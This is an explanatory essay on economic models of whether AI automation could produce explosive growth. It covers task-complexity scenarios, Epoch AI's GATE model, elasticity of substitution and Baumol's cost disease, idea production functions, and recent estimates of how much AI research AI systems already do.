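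That result has little margin for error. It leaves out wear. If AI workers and other capital lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to save 40 percent of its output, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain. At the higher figure of 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output to reach the threshold. The calculation also assumes that software is as efficient as the brain, and it leaves out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial welding robot alone costs around $100,000.

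Falling prices have the opposite effect. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the cost of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut it to a sixteenth after a decade. Even the $150,000 worker would then cost less than $10,000. Their argument is stronger the longer it takes to develop AI that can replace people.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

The *AK* equation describes an economy after full automation. Korinek and Suh also modelled the transition to it. They split work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding a column of numbers ranks near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground ranks far higher, even though people find walking easy.

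As computing power grows, machines can do tasks higher up this ranking, and the rest still require people. The maximum complexity machines can handle rises at a steady exponential rate, so the pace of automation depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity. If there is a most complex human task, machines become able to do it on a definite date, and automation is then complete. Korinek and Suh's reason to expect such a limit is that the brain has finite computing capacity. If there is no most complex task, people always keep some work.

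They simulated four versions:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all | About 2 percent | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | 18 percent in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | 18 percent in the long run, with an earlier takeoff | Collapse after about 3 years |
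| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then the rest ever more slowly | Returns towards 2 percent in the long run | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Korinek and Suh assumed that AGI would arrive in 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, to match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The same model produces 2 percent or 18 percent growth depending on which ranking of tasks they feed into it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's shorter account of the scenarios, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them.

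The 18 percent growth rate follows from the *AK* equation because full automation raises the return on additional capital. Korinek and Suh set *A* at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent. An *A* of 0.5 doesn't make the machines especially productive, since the paper's starting values imply output of 0.46 per unit of capital when people still do much of the work. At the start, an extra $100 of capital raises annual output by about $16, because the workforce is fixed. After full automation, it raises output by $50. Households respond by saving 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18.

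If households saved 25 percent instead, the same fully automated economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year. The model therefore needs a saving rate well above the 40 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu mention for East Asia. Saving might rise that far, since income would shift from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But Trammell and Korinek note that it could fall, for example if most of the capital belongs to retired people who want to spend their wealth.

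On Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages in the AGI scenarios end at about 36 percent of their starting level, because a worker can then earn only what a machine doing the same work earns. With the initial capital stock, the fall comes when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, since the remaining work no longer keeps everyone busy and some people have to compete with machines. Building more capital postpones that point, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. In the fourth scenario, automation outpaces investment at first, but investment later catches up.

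The wage result is less certain than the growth result. Trammell and Korinek show that wages could rise rapidly if machines were good but imperfect substitutes for people, because abundant machines would make the remaining differences between human and machine work valuable. They conclude that economists can say little today about whether wages would rise or fall.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Korinek and Suh's frontier rises at a fixed rate whatever happens in the economy, but in *GATE* it depends on investment. Spending on AI buys computing power, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, which funds more spending on AI.

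The first step turns money into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. The adjustment matters because studies have found that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given standard halves every 9 to 16 months. The money can buy chips or fund research on better chips or better software. Better software improves every chip already in use, unlike better chip designs, which benefit only new chips.

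The economy then uses its computing power to train AI systems and to run them. Training larger systems extends the range of tasks that AI can do. Running them supplies "digital workers" for those tasks, and more computing power supplies more workers. Letting a system compute for longer on a hard problem can partly make up for less training, up to a limit.

An assumed curve links the effective compute used in training to the share of tasks that AI can automate. It starts where larger systems begin to take over new tasks and ends where they can do everything. Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same number of additional tasks. If, for illustration, the curve started at 10^30 operations and ended at 10^35, each tenfold increase would automate another fifth of the tasks that people did at the start. Users can change both points, and so decide how much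 compute full automation takes.

In the model, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and several kinds of AI spending to maximize long-run consumption. The planner normally knows the whole curve in advance. Expanding chip production quickly is disproportionately expensive and chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year, which slows the process down. The heat from computers sets a final limit. Tasks that AI cannot yet do also hold output back, with a default elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. The model leaves out TFP growth, so output rises only because the economy accumulates digital workers and other capital. As automation nears completion, the model behaves more and more like the *AK* economy.

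Growth speeds up long before machines can do all the work. Potlogea and Ho report that, at the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Unlike in the *AK* example, people still do most of the tasks in these results. Growth is high because large level effects arrive quickly. If machines take over 30 percent of tasks, do them in unlimited quantity, and free everyone to work on the other 70 percent, the economy's total labour input rises about 2.5 times at the default elasticity. That is an increase of 20 percent a year if spread over five years, but less than 4 percent a year if spread over 25. High growth under partial automation therefore depends on fast automation and on workers moving easily to the remaining tasks.

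Potlogea and Ho tested less favourable conditions. They assumed that AI research was less rewarding for investors, that investors saw a 50 percent chance that AI would never get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers could not switch to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passed 30 percent a year around full automation.

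The model's investment figures are another reason for doubt. At the default settings, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to their Stargate data centres. The planner spends this much because full automation would let AI do the work for which people worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year. Adding investor uncertainty and lower returns to research reduces the figure only to about 15 percent of world output.

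Potlogea and Ho say they do not fully understand the gap. They think it is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that investors may see something important that the model leaves out. They consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Because investment determines how fast tasks become automated, an error in projected investment would affect the growth rates at 30 or 40 percent automation as well as the dates when automation reaches those levels.

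*GATE* also leaves out robotics and the time firms take to adopt new technology, which makes growth too fast, and TFP growth, which makes it too slow. No setting tests whether full automation is possible. Even when investors in the model doubt it, the true curve always ends at 100 percent, because the developers wanted to study the transition to AGI. *GATE* can produce a date for full automation only because users supply the amount of computing it requires.

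### Limited resources

Trammell and Korinek compared many growth models and concluded that automating production would probably raise growth dramatically even without automating research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research as well would speed up the change, but the effects of automating research alone are less certain.

The most common objection is that land, energy or minerals would limit growth in place of labour. When Korinek and Suh added to their model a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, growth eventually stopped. Trammell and Korinek are more optimistic, mainly because they let technology keep improving. In their model, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy cannot accumulate. Today those inputs are mostly labour and receive about two-thirds of income,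 so progress of 1 percent a year supports growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced labour and the only such inputs left were natural resources, with 5 percent of income, the same progress would support growth of 20 percent.

The actual share of natural resources is below 5 percent and has not risen noticeably. It could rise if output grew many times over and resources became harder to replace, and growth would then slow again. Trammell and Korinek expect this to happen only after a substantial period of fast growth.

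They also acknowledge that the economy does not yet appear to be on the verge of this change. The economist William Nordhaus proposed several signs to look for, such as an accelerating growth rate and a rapidly rising share of computing in the capital stock, and an update to 2025 found neither. This is evidence that the transformation had not begun by then, but weaker evidence about whether it will, since some of the models predict a sudden change with little warning.

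### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the objections

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine reasons why AI that can replace human workers might still fail to bring growth of 30 percent a year. They gave each a range for the probability that it would prevent such growth:

| Objection | Probability that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33 percent |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33 percent |
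| Automation takes many decades | 10–33 percent |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33 percent |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33 percent |
| Research turns out harder than expected | 1–10 percent |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10 percent |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10 percent |
| Output reaches fundamental physical limits | 1–10 percent |

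These are judgements, though some are supported by arithmetic. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 percent of habitable land, which leaves room for nearly a hundredfold expansion. At 30 percent growth a year, output would multiply by 100 in less than 18 years, so a shortage of land might end explosive growth fairly soon but would not prevent it from starting.

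Slow automation is one of the objections Erdil and Besiroglu take most seriously. If full automation multiplied output by 10,000, growth would average only 12 percent a year over an 80-year transition, but 30 percent over a 35-year one. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the transition could plausibly take, based on other researchers' estimates of how much more computing the hardest tasks need than the easiest. Those estimates are speculative, and physical work could be much harder to automate than they suggest.

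On regulation, they cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out both workers and machines. The case shows how hard it is for one country to contain a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict AI at home, where they can inspect data centres and require human supervision in hospitals and courts.

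Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can be high. If they were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are likely to succeed or fail together, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. For instance, if very capable AI is good at finding ways around one bottleneck, it will probably be good at getting around others.

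Overall, they judge explosive growth this century to be about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and they consider anyone who puts the chance below 20 percent unreasonably sceptical. The review's arguments take AI able to replace workers as given and address what it would do to growth. They say in a footnote that the review does not argue for their unconditional forecast of about even odds by 2100.

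## Why does nearly full automation differ so much from full automation?

If machines can do all the work, an economy can keep growing by building more machines. If people still have to do 1 percent of it, machines can make the economy far richer, but growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at that 1 percent. The formula behind the earlier two-task example, in which output could at most double, also gives the size of this gain.

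### The ceiling on output

Imagine an economy without capital, where people spread their work evenly over many equally important tasks. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and *x* is the amount of work that goes into each one, the standard formula is

output = [average of *x*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At the start every *x* is 1, so output is 1. AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free, and the economy can have as much of them as it wants. With σ below 1, the inner exponent is negative, and an unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The free tasks therefore add nothing to the average, which falls to 1 − *s*. The outer exponent is negative too, so a smaller average means more output:

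output if workers cannot move = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the workers whom AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work, and output rises by that factor again:

output if workers move = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives both results for an elasticity of 0.5. Because the tasks are equally important, *s* is also their share of spending before AI arrives.

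| Share of spending that becomes free | Output if workers move | Output if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 percent | 1.10 times | 1.05 times |
| 50 percent | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| 100 percent | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The first row uses Acemoglu's estimate of how much of the economy's work AI will affect in ten years. He assumes that AI cuts the cost of that work by about 14 percent. Even if AI did that work at no cost, output would rise by no more than 10 percent, so a forecaster who expects much larger gains has to expect AI to do a much larger share of the economy's work.

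Near full automation, small differences in the share of work automated have large effects on potential output. If workers can move between tasks, each halving of the work left to people quadruples the ceiling on output. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation therefore raises that ceiling by the same factor as automating the first half of all work.

Every ceiling in the table is a limit on the total rise in output. An economy that automates 90 percent of its work can become 100 times richer, and then this source of growth runs out. Growth would average 58 percent a year if the change took ten years, but less than 5 percent if it took a century.

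Erdil and Besiroglu use the 100-fold figure to argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if people kept some essential work. They consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because AI labour is not free or unlimited. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers as capable as people, fewer than the 165 million in the US labour force. They also had no good evidence on how much of the work people would keep. If people kept 25 percent instead of 10, output could rise to at most 16 times today's level.

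### Baumol's cost disease

Economists knew a version of this problem long before modern AI, and call it Baumol's cost disease after William Baumol. Productivity rises quickly in some parts of the economy and slowly in others. For example, a factory can make televisions with a fraction of the labour it once needed, but a nursery teacher still looks after about as many children as before. The fast-improving goods become cheap and the slow-improving ones take up more of what people spend, so growth depends increasingly on the parts that improve slowly.

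Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as possibly the next phase of a process that ran from steam and electricity to semiconductors. In their model, automation keeps moving tasks to machines, while the cost disease keeps shifting spending towards the tasks that people still do. These two forces can offset each other, so growth can stay moderate even when machines do almost all tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that this is why Aghion and colleagues stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

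The cost disease does not always dominate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which machines become more productive as they accumulate data. Even with an elasticity below 1, they take over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the drag from the tasks that remain.

### Jones and Tonetti's projection

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to measure these forces in US data and project them forward. In its model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

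No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

Level effects can add up to steady growth. As people's share of tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent, people put more labour into each task they still did. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling formula for workers who move gives a sixfold rise in output per worker, or about 2.5 percent a year. Actual output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have missed at least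 87 percent of its TFP growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If those estimates are twice the true pace, the minimum drops to 0.1 points. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

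They simulate two cases for the future. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones updates this case in May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, with growth reaching 13 percent.

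Automation also speeds up the production of ideas in both cases, which in turn speeds up automation. The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, and in the fast case the equations give infinite income before 2060. In the slow case, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of growth statistics might not show which one is coming.

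### What the small examples leave out

Jones and Tonetti also give simpler examples, which have become popular outside the paper. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work for free, and that work accounted for a third of GDP, their formula gives a gain of about 19 percent, though the paper reports 18. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a similar example from Jones's published essay, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent, which implies an elasticity of only 0.2.

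The formula in these examples assumes that workers cannot move to other tasks. But an economy that no longer needed anyone for cognitive work would free many people for other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and capital were not a constraint, the gain in the first example would be 78 percent instead of 19 percent, and output in the second would more than double.

Some of that extra gain would take a long time to arrive, since an accountant would need training and tools to become an electrician. The 19 percent figure is therefore a better guide to the first years after such a change than to the decades that follow. Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations let workers move, but growth still accelerates slowly, which they attribute to the low elasticity between tasks.

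### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. A later draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post critical of their conclusions. They rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, since no study they cite measures substitution between tasks directly.

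Those estimates vary. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Oberfield and Raval that found 0.5 to 0.7 and one by Young that found 0.4 to 0.5. They also cite a survey by Gechert and colleagues, reporting a typical median of about 0.5 in their earlier draft and a mean of 0.3 in the later one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a different survey, by Knoblach and colleagues, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

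Jones and Tonetti argue that all such figures are upper bounds. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that machines already do, and also give them tasks that workers used to do. Capital therefore replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another.

They also cite the share of income that goes to computers as evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet that share has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If the elasticity were above 1, the share should have risen as computing became cheaper. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it does not distinguish 0.2 from 0.7.

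Their history of automation narrows the range somewhat. With an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that everything except automation made private business at least 0.9 percent less productive each year. That is hard to believe, so either the elasticity is lower or ChatGPT overestimated how fast machines took over tasks.

The choice matters a great deal for the ceiling. This is how far output could rise if people still had to do 10 percent of the work:

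| Elasticity | Output if workers move | Output if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | About 2,200 times | About 220 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu thought that an elasticity below about one third would prevent massive increases in output, but they considered values that low implausible. Jones and Tonetti now use such values, and the increase is still massive if workers can move to the remaining tasks. Even with an elasticity of zero, where more of one task cannot make up for less of another, ten times as many people could work on each remaining task, and output would rise tenfold.

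The elasticity may also change as automation advances. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that production has many stages, some more flexible than others. As work that people can do remotely becomes abundant, the inflexible stages matter more, and the economy behaves as if its elasticity had fallen. Estimates from ordinary changes in wages and prices would then be too high for an economy with thousands of times more machine labour.

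In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) expects change in the opposite direction. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, but real inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding production back. They had those reasons over the past 70 years too, so the historical data already reflect some of this effort. Coey's stronger objection is that AI could make the effort more successful than before, and parameters fitted to past data cannot reflect that.

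### Epoch AI's reply

Potlogea and Ho conclude from GATE that people overrate the cost disease. In their simulations, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it usually still accelerates greatly when bottlenecks are much stronger. GATE's elasticity of about 0.6 is higher than Jones and Tonetti's, which explains part of the difference, but the pace of automation explains more.

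The ceiling formula for workers who move lets us separate the two. The table shows how fast output would grow at different rates of automation if AI did its tasks for free and nothing else in the economy improved.

| Pace of automation | Fall in people's share of tasks, per year | Growth with elasticity 0.3 | Growth with elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private business since 1950 | 1.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.3 percent |
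| US computer industry, 1987 to 2017 | 4.2 percent | 6 percent | 11 percent |
| 30 percent of all tasks in five years | 7 percent | 11 percent | 20 percent |
| 90 percent of all tasks in ten years | 21 percent | 39 percent | 78 percent |

Doubling the elasticity roughly doubles growth in each row. Moving from the historical pace of automation in private business to the fastest pace in the table multiplies growth by 16 to 18. A forecaster can therefore accept Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity and still predict explosive growth if machines take over most work within about a decade.

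GATE's fast pace comes from very heavy investment, which makes sense in the model largely because full automation is coming. The 20 percent growth rate therefore applies to an economy on its way to automating everything. If AI stalled at 30 percent of tasks, growth that fast would end within about five years. When Potlogea and Ho tested less favourable conditions, they also did not include slow adoption by firms, which would directly slow automation.

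Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but disagrees about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building, for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the weak links would be things like energy instead of human labour, and growth would reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The main evidence for this faster pace is AI's rapid improvement on tests of cognitive work, which may be a poor guide to physical work. But Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether recent AI has changed the pace.

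## What does automating research add?

Automating research can raise growth through new technology, which makes both workers and machines more productive. This is separate from the gain when machines take over existing work, which can raise output without any new inventions. Many low forecasts, including Acemoglu's, leave out the effect of automating research. If AI can do research, it can help design better AI, which can then do more research, and growth could keep speeding up. Whether that happens depends largely on how fast new ideas get harder to find.

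### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to the effort that goes into finding them:

new ideas per year = ν*R*^λ *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of existing ideas, which economists usually measure by productivity. *R* is research input, such as the number of researchers, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. They can make new discoveries easier, as the microscope did for biologists, or harder, because the easiest ones have already been made.

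Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = ν*R*^λ / *A*^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as ideas accumulate, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that 1−φ is about 3.1 for the whole US economy, assuming λ is 1. At that value, research input has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep productivity growing by 1 percent.

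Suppose AI doubles research input overnight in such an economy, and input then keeps growing by 3.1 percent a year as before. Productivity growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent a year. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and after 22 years growth has fallen back to 1.3 percent. Productivity is by then 14 percent higher than it would have been, and the gain eventually levels off at 25 percent. A one-time rise in research input, however large, therefore raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. A tenfold increase would eventually roughly double productivity.

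### When software does the research

Now suppose AI software does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Let *A* stand for the quality of the software, on a scale where doubling *A* doubles the research that the same chips can do. Research input is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

growth of software quality = constant × *A*^(λ−(1−φ))

If λ is greater than 1−φ, the exponent is positive, so software improves faster as it gets better, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller than 1−φ, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the research.

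Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, express the same test as a single number, *r* = λ/(1−φ). It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies an *r* of 0.32 for the whole economy, which is far too low. Estimates for software are higher, but researchers dispute them. The table compares the economy-wide figure with four software estimates listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including the paper's own. The last column uses λ = 1.

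| Field | *r* | Range | Time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | – | 4.3 times as long |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times as long |
| AI systems, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times as long |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times as long |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times as long |

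Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The 1.07 in the middle row compares how fast AI has become more efficient, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast research staff at the leading AI companies has grown, about 2.4-fold a year. The staff figure is fairly reliable, so most of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency figure, which pools four estimates. Using only the lowest would give an *r* of about 0.1, and using only the highest about 1.4.

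The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. If they are right, much of the apparent improvement in software needed more computing power to have its effect, and it might not continue on a fixed number of chips. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, can see data that outsiders can't. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what AI models can do. But we can't infer from a large contribution by algorithms how much research effort or computing power each improvement took.

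A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over new research tasks as well as become more efficient. If AI only gets more efficient at the same tasks, it will eventually have to wait for people to do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests both requirements in 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Both hold in 49 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent, AI takes over tasks fast enough but efficiency improves too slowly, and in 7 percent the reverse happens. The 49 percent depends on which input ranges the simulations use, so it is not a probability, but it does show that existing data cannot settle whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

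In this model, people always keep some research tasks, but progress can still explode if their share of the tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

### Linked research sectors

AI researchers also depend on chips, which depend on other technology and on money. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second loop, the economic feedback loop, better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. If the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas, growth becomes explosive, by which they mean that the growth rate keeps rising.

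A simplified calculation shows how small contributions can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. The amount of research that machines can do is the quality of their software times the quality of their chips times the number of chips, so doublings of each add up. If software improves at the rate estimated for chess, doubling research effort raises machine research capacity by 0.83 doublings. Progress then slows down unless better or more numerous chips add at least the remaining 0.17.

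Next, suppose machines also do 5 percent of the research on chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that *r* for chip technology is perhaps 4, not accounting for the view of some experts that current designs are approaching physical limits. Five percent of 4 is 0.2, which brings the total to 1.03, just above the threshold. If machines also do 5 percent of the work of producing goods, extra machines raise the output available to buy chips, which adds roughly another 0.05. The calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between machine and human work, which favors AI because it means no task ever becomes a hard limit.

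Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated, the simulation produces a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. No real economy could reach one, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that any acceleration is only part of an S-shaped curve that flattens near physical limits. The result is better read as very fast growth within a few years of fully automating software research.

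The forecast is also conditional because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated. The result holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. The speed of automation also explains why Epoch AI's simulations differed from Jones and Tonetti's.

Adding more feedback loops makes acceleration more likely. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give about a 50 percent chance that fully automated software research would accelerate by itself, leaving aside any human decision to slow down. They raise this to about 75 percent if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90 percent if robots build the chips as well. They describe these figures as very rough. The last figure assumes machines that can do physical work, which would take much more capable AI than the first.

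### Computing power and experiments

AI developers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this need for experiments out of its model but calls it one of the biggest potential obstacles. Published estimates of how easily research labour can replace computing power range from not at all to quite easily. If it can't replace computing power at all, a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more chips for their experiments.

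An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power researchers used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of the fall. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for computing power.

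Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate how much such limits matter. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, though the two have worked together.) His framework needs three numbers: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. For the last he mostly uses a value equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In the United States, about two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to equipment, buildings and materials. From there he works out how much faster research could go on the same budget:

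| What AI does | Greatest possible speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now, infinitely well | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now, infinitely well | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90 percent of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

AI that excels at only a few research tasks therefore adds little. For a tenfold speed-up, it has to take over about half of researchers' tasks, no matter how capable it is. If it takes over 80 percent, the same speed-up requires research machines to be only ten times as productive as they are now.

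Evidence for the low elasticity comes from a study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The typical field had a value close to the one Jones uses. However, the study measured the effect of differences between team members, and machines might combine with people in other ways. Jones also argues from experience that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast.

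The 225-fold figure is based on the assumption that telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive. That is close to the truth in pure mathematics, which needs little equipment, but not in drug development. Suppose experiments take up one-sixth of research spending and AI does everything else for free. By the same formula, research could speed up 36 times if laboratories spent the savings on more experiments, but only 6 times if they could not run more experiments than they do now.

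If ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, even a 36-fold speed-up in research across the whole economy would not permanently raise productivity growth. Productivity would eventually be about three times as high as otherwise, with much of the gain coming early. Productivity growth that had been 1 percent a year would jump to 36 percent, then fall to about 6 percent within five years. Faster research could thus produce a short burst of explosive growth without any self-sustaining acceleration, if firms could put new ideas to use that fast.

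AI probably could not speed up research evenly. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields hold back the economy through Baumol's cost disease.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests show what AI models can do, but not how much those models speed up the development of new ones. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing internal figures.

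*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released by Anthropic in September, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. To produce the estimate, staff sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and had AI models rate how far AI had taken it over.

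If Claude did that 26 percent for free and staff moved to the remaining work, the ceiling formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a speed-up of at most 1.8 times. That fits Anthropic's assessment in August, when it said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

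METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined the pace of progress at Anthropic by studying the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help explained much of the change. This is the most direct evidence so far of a faster pace, but readers cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

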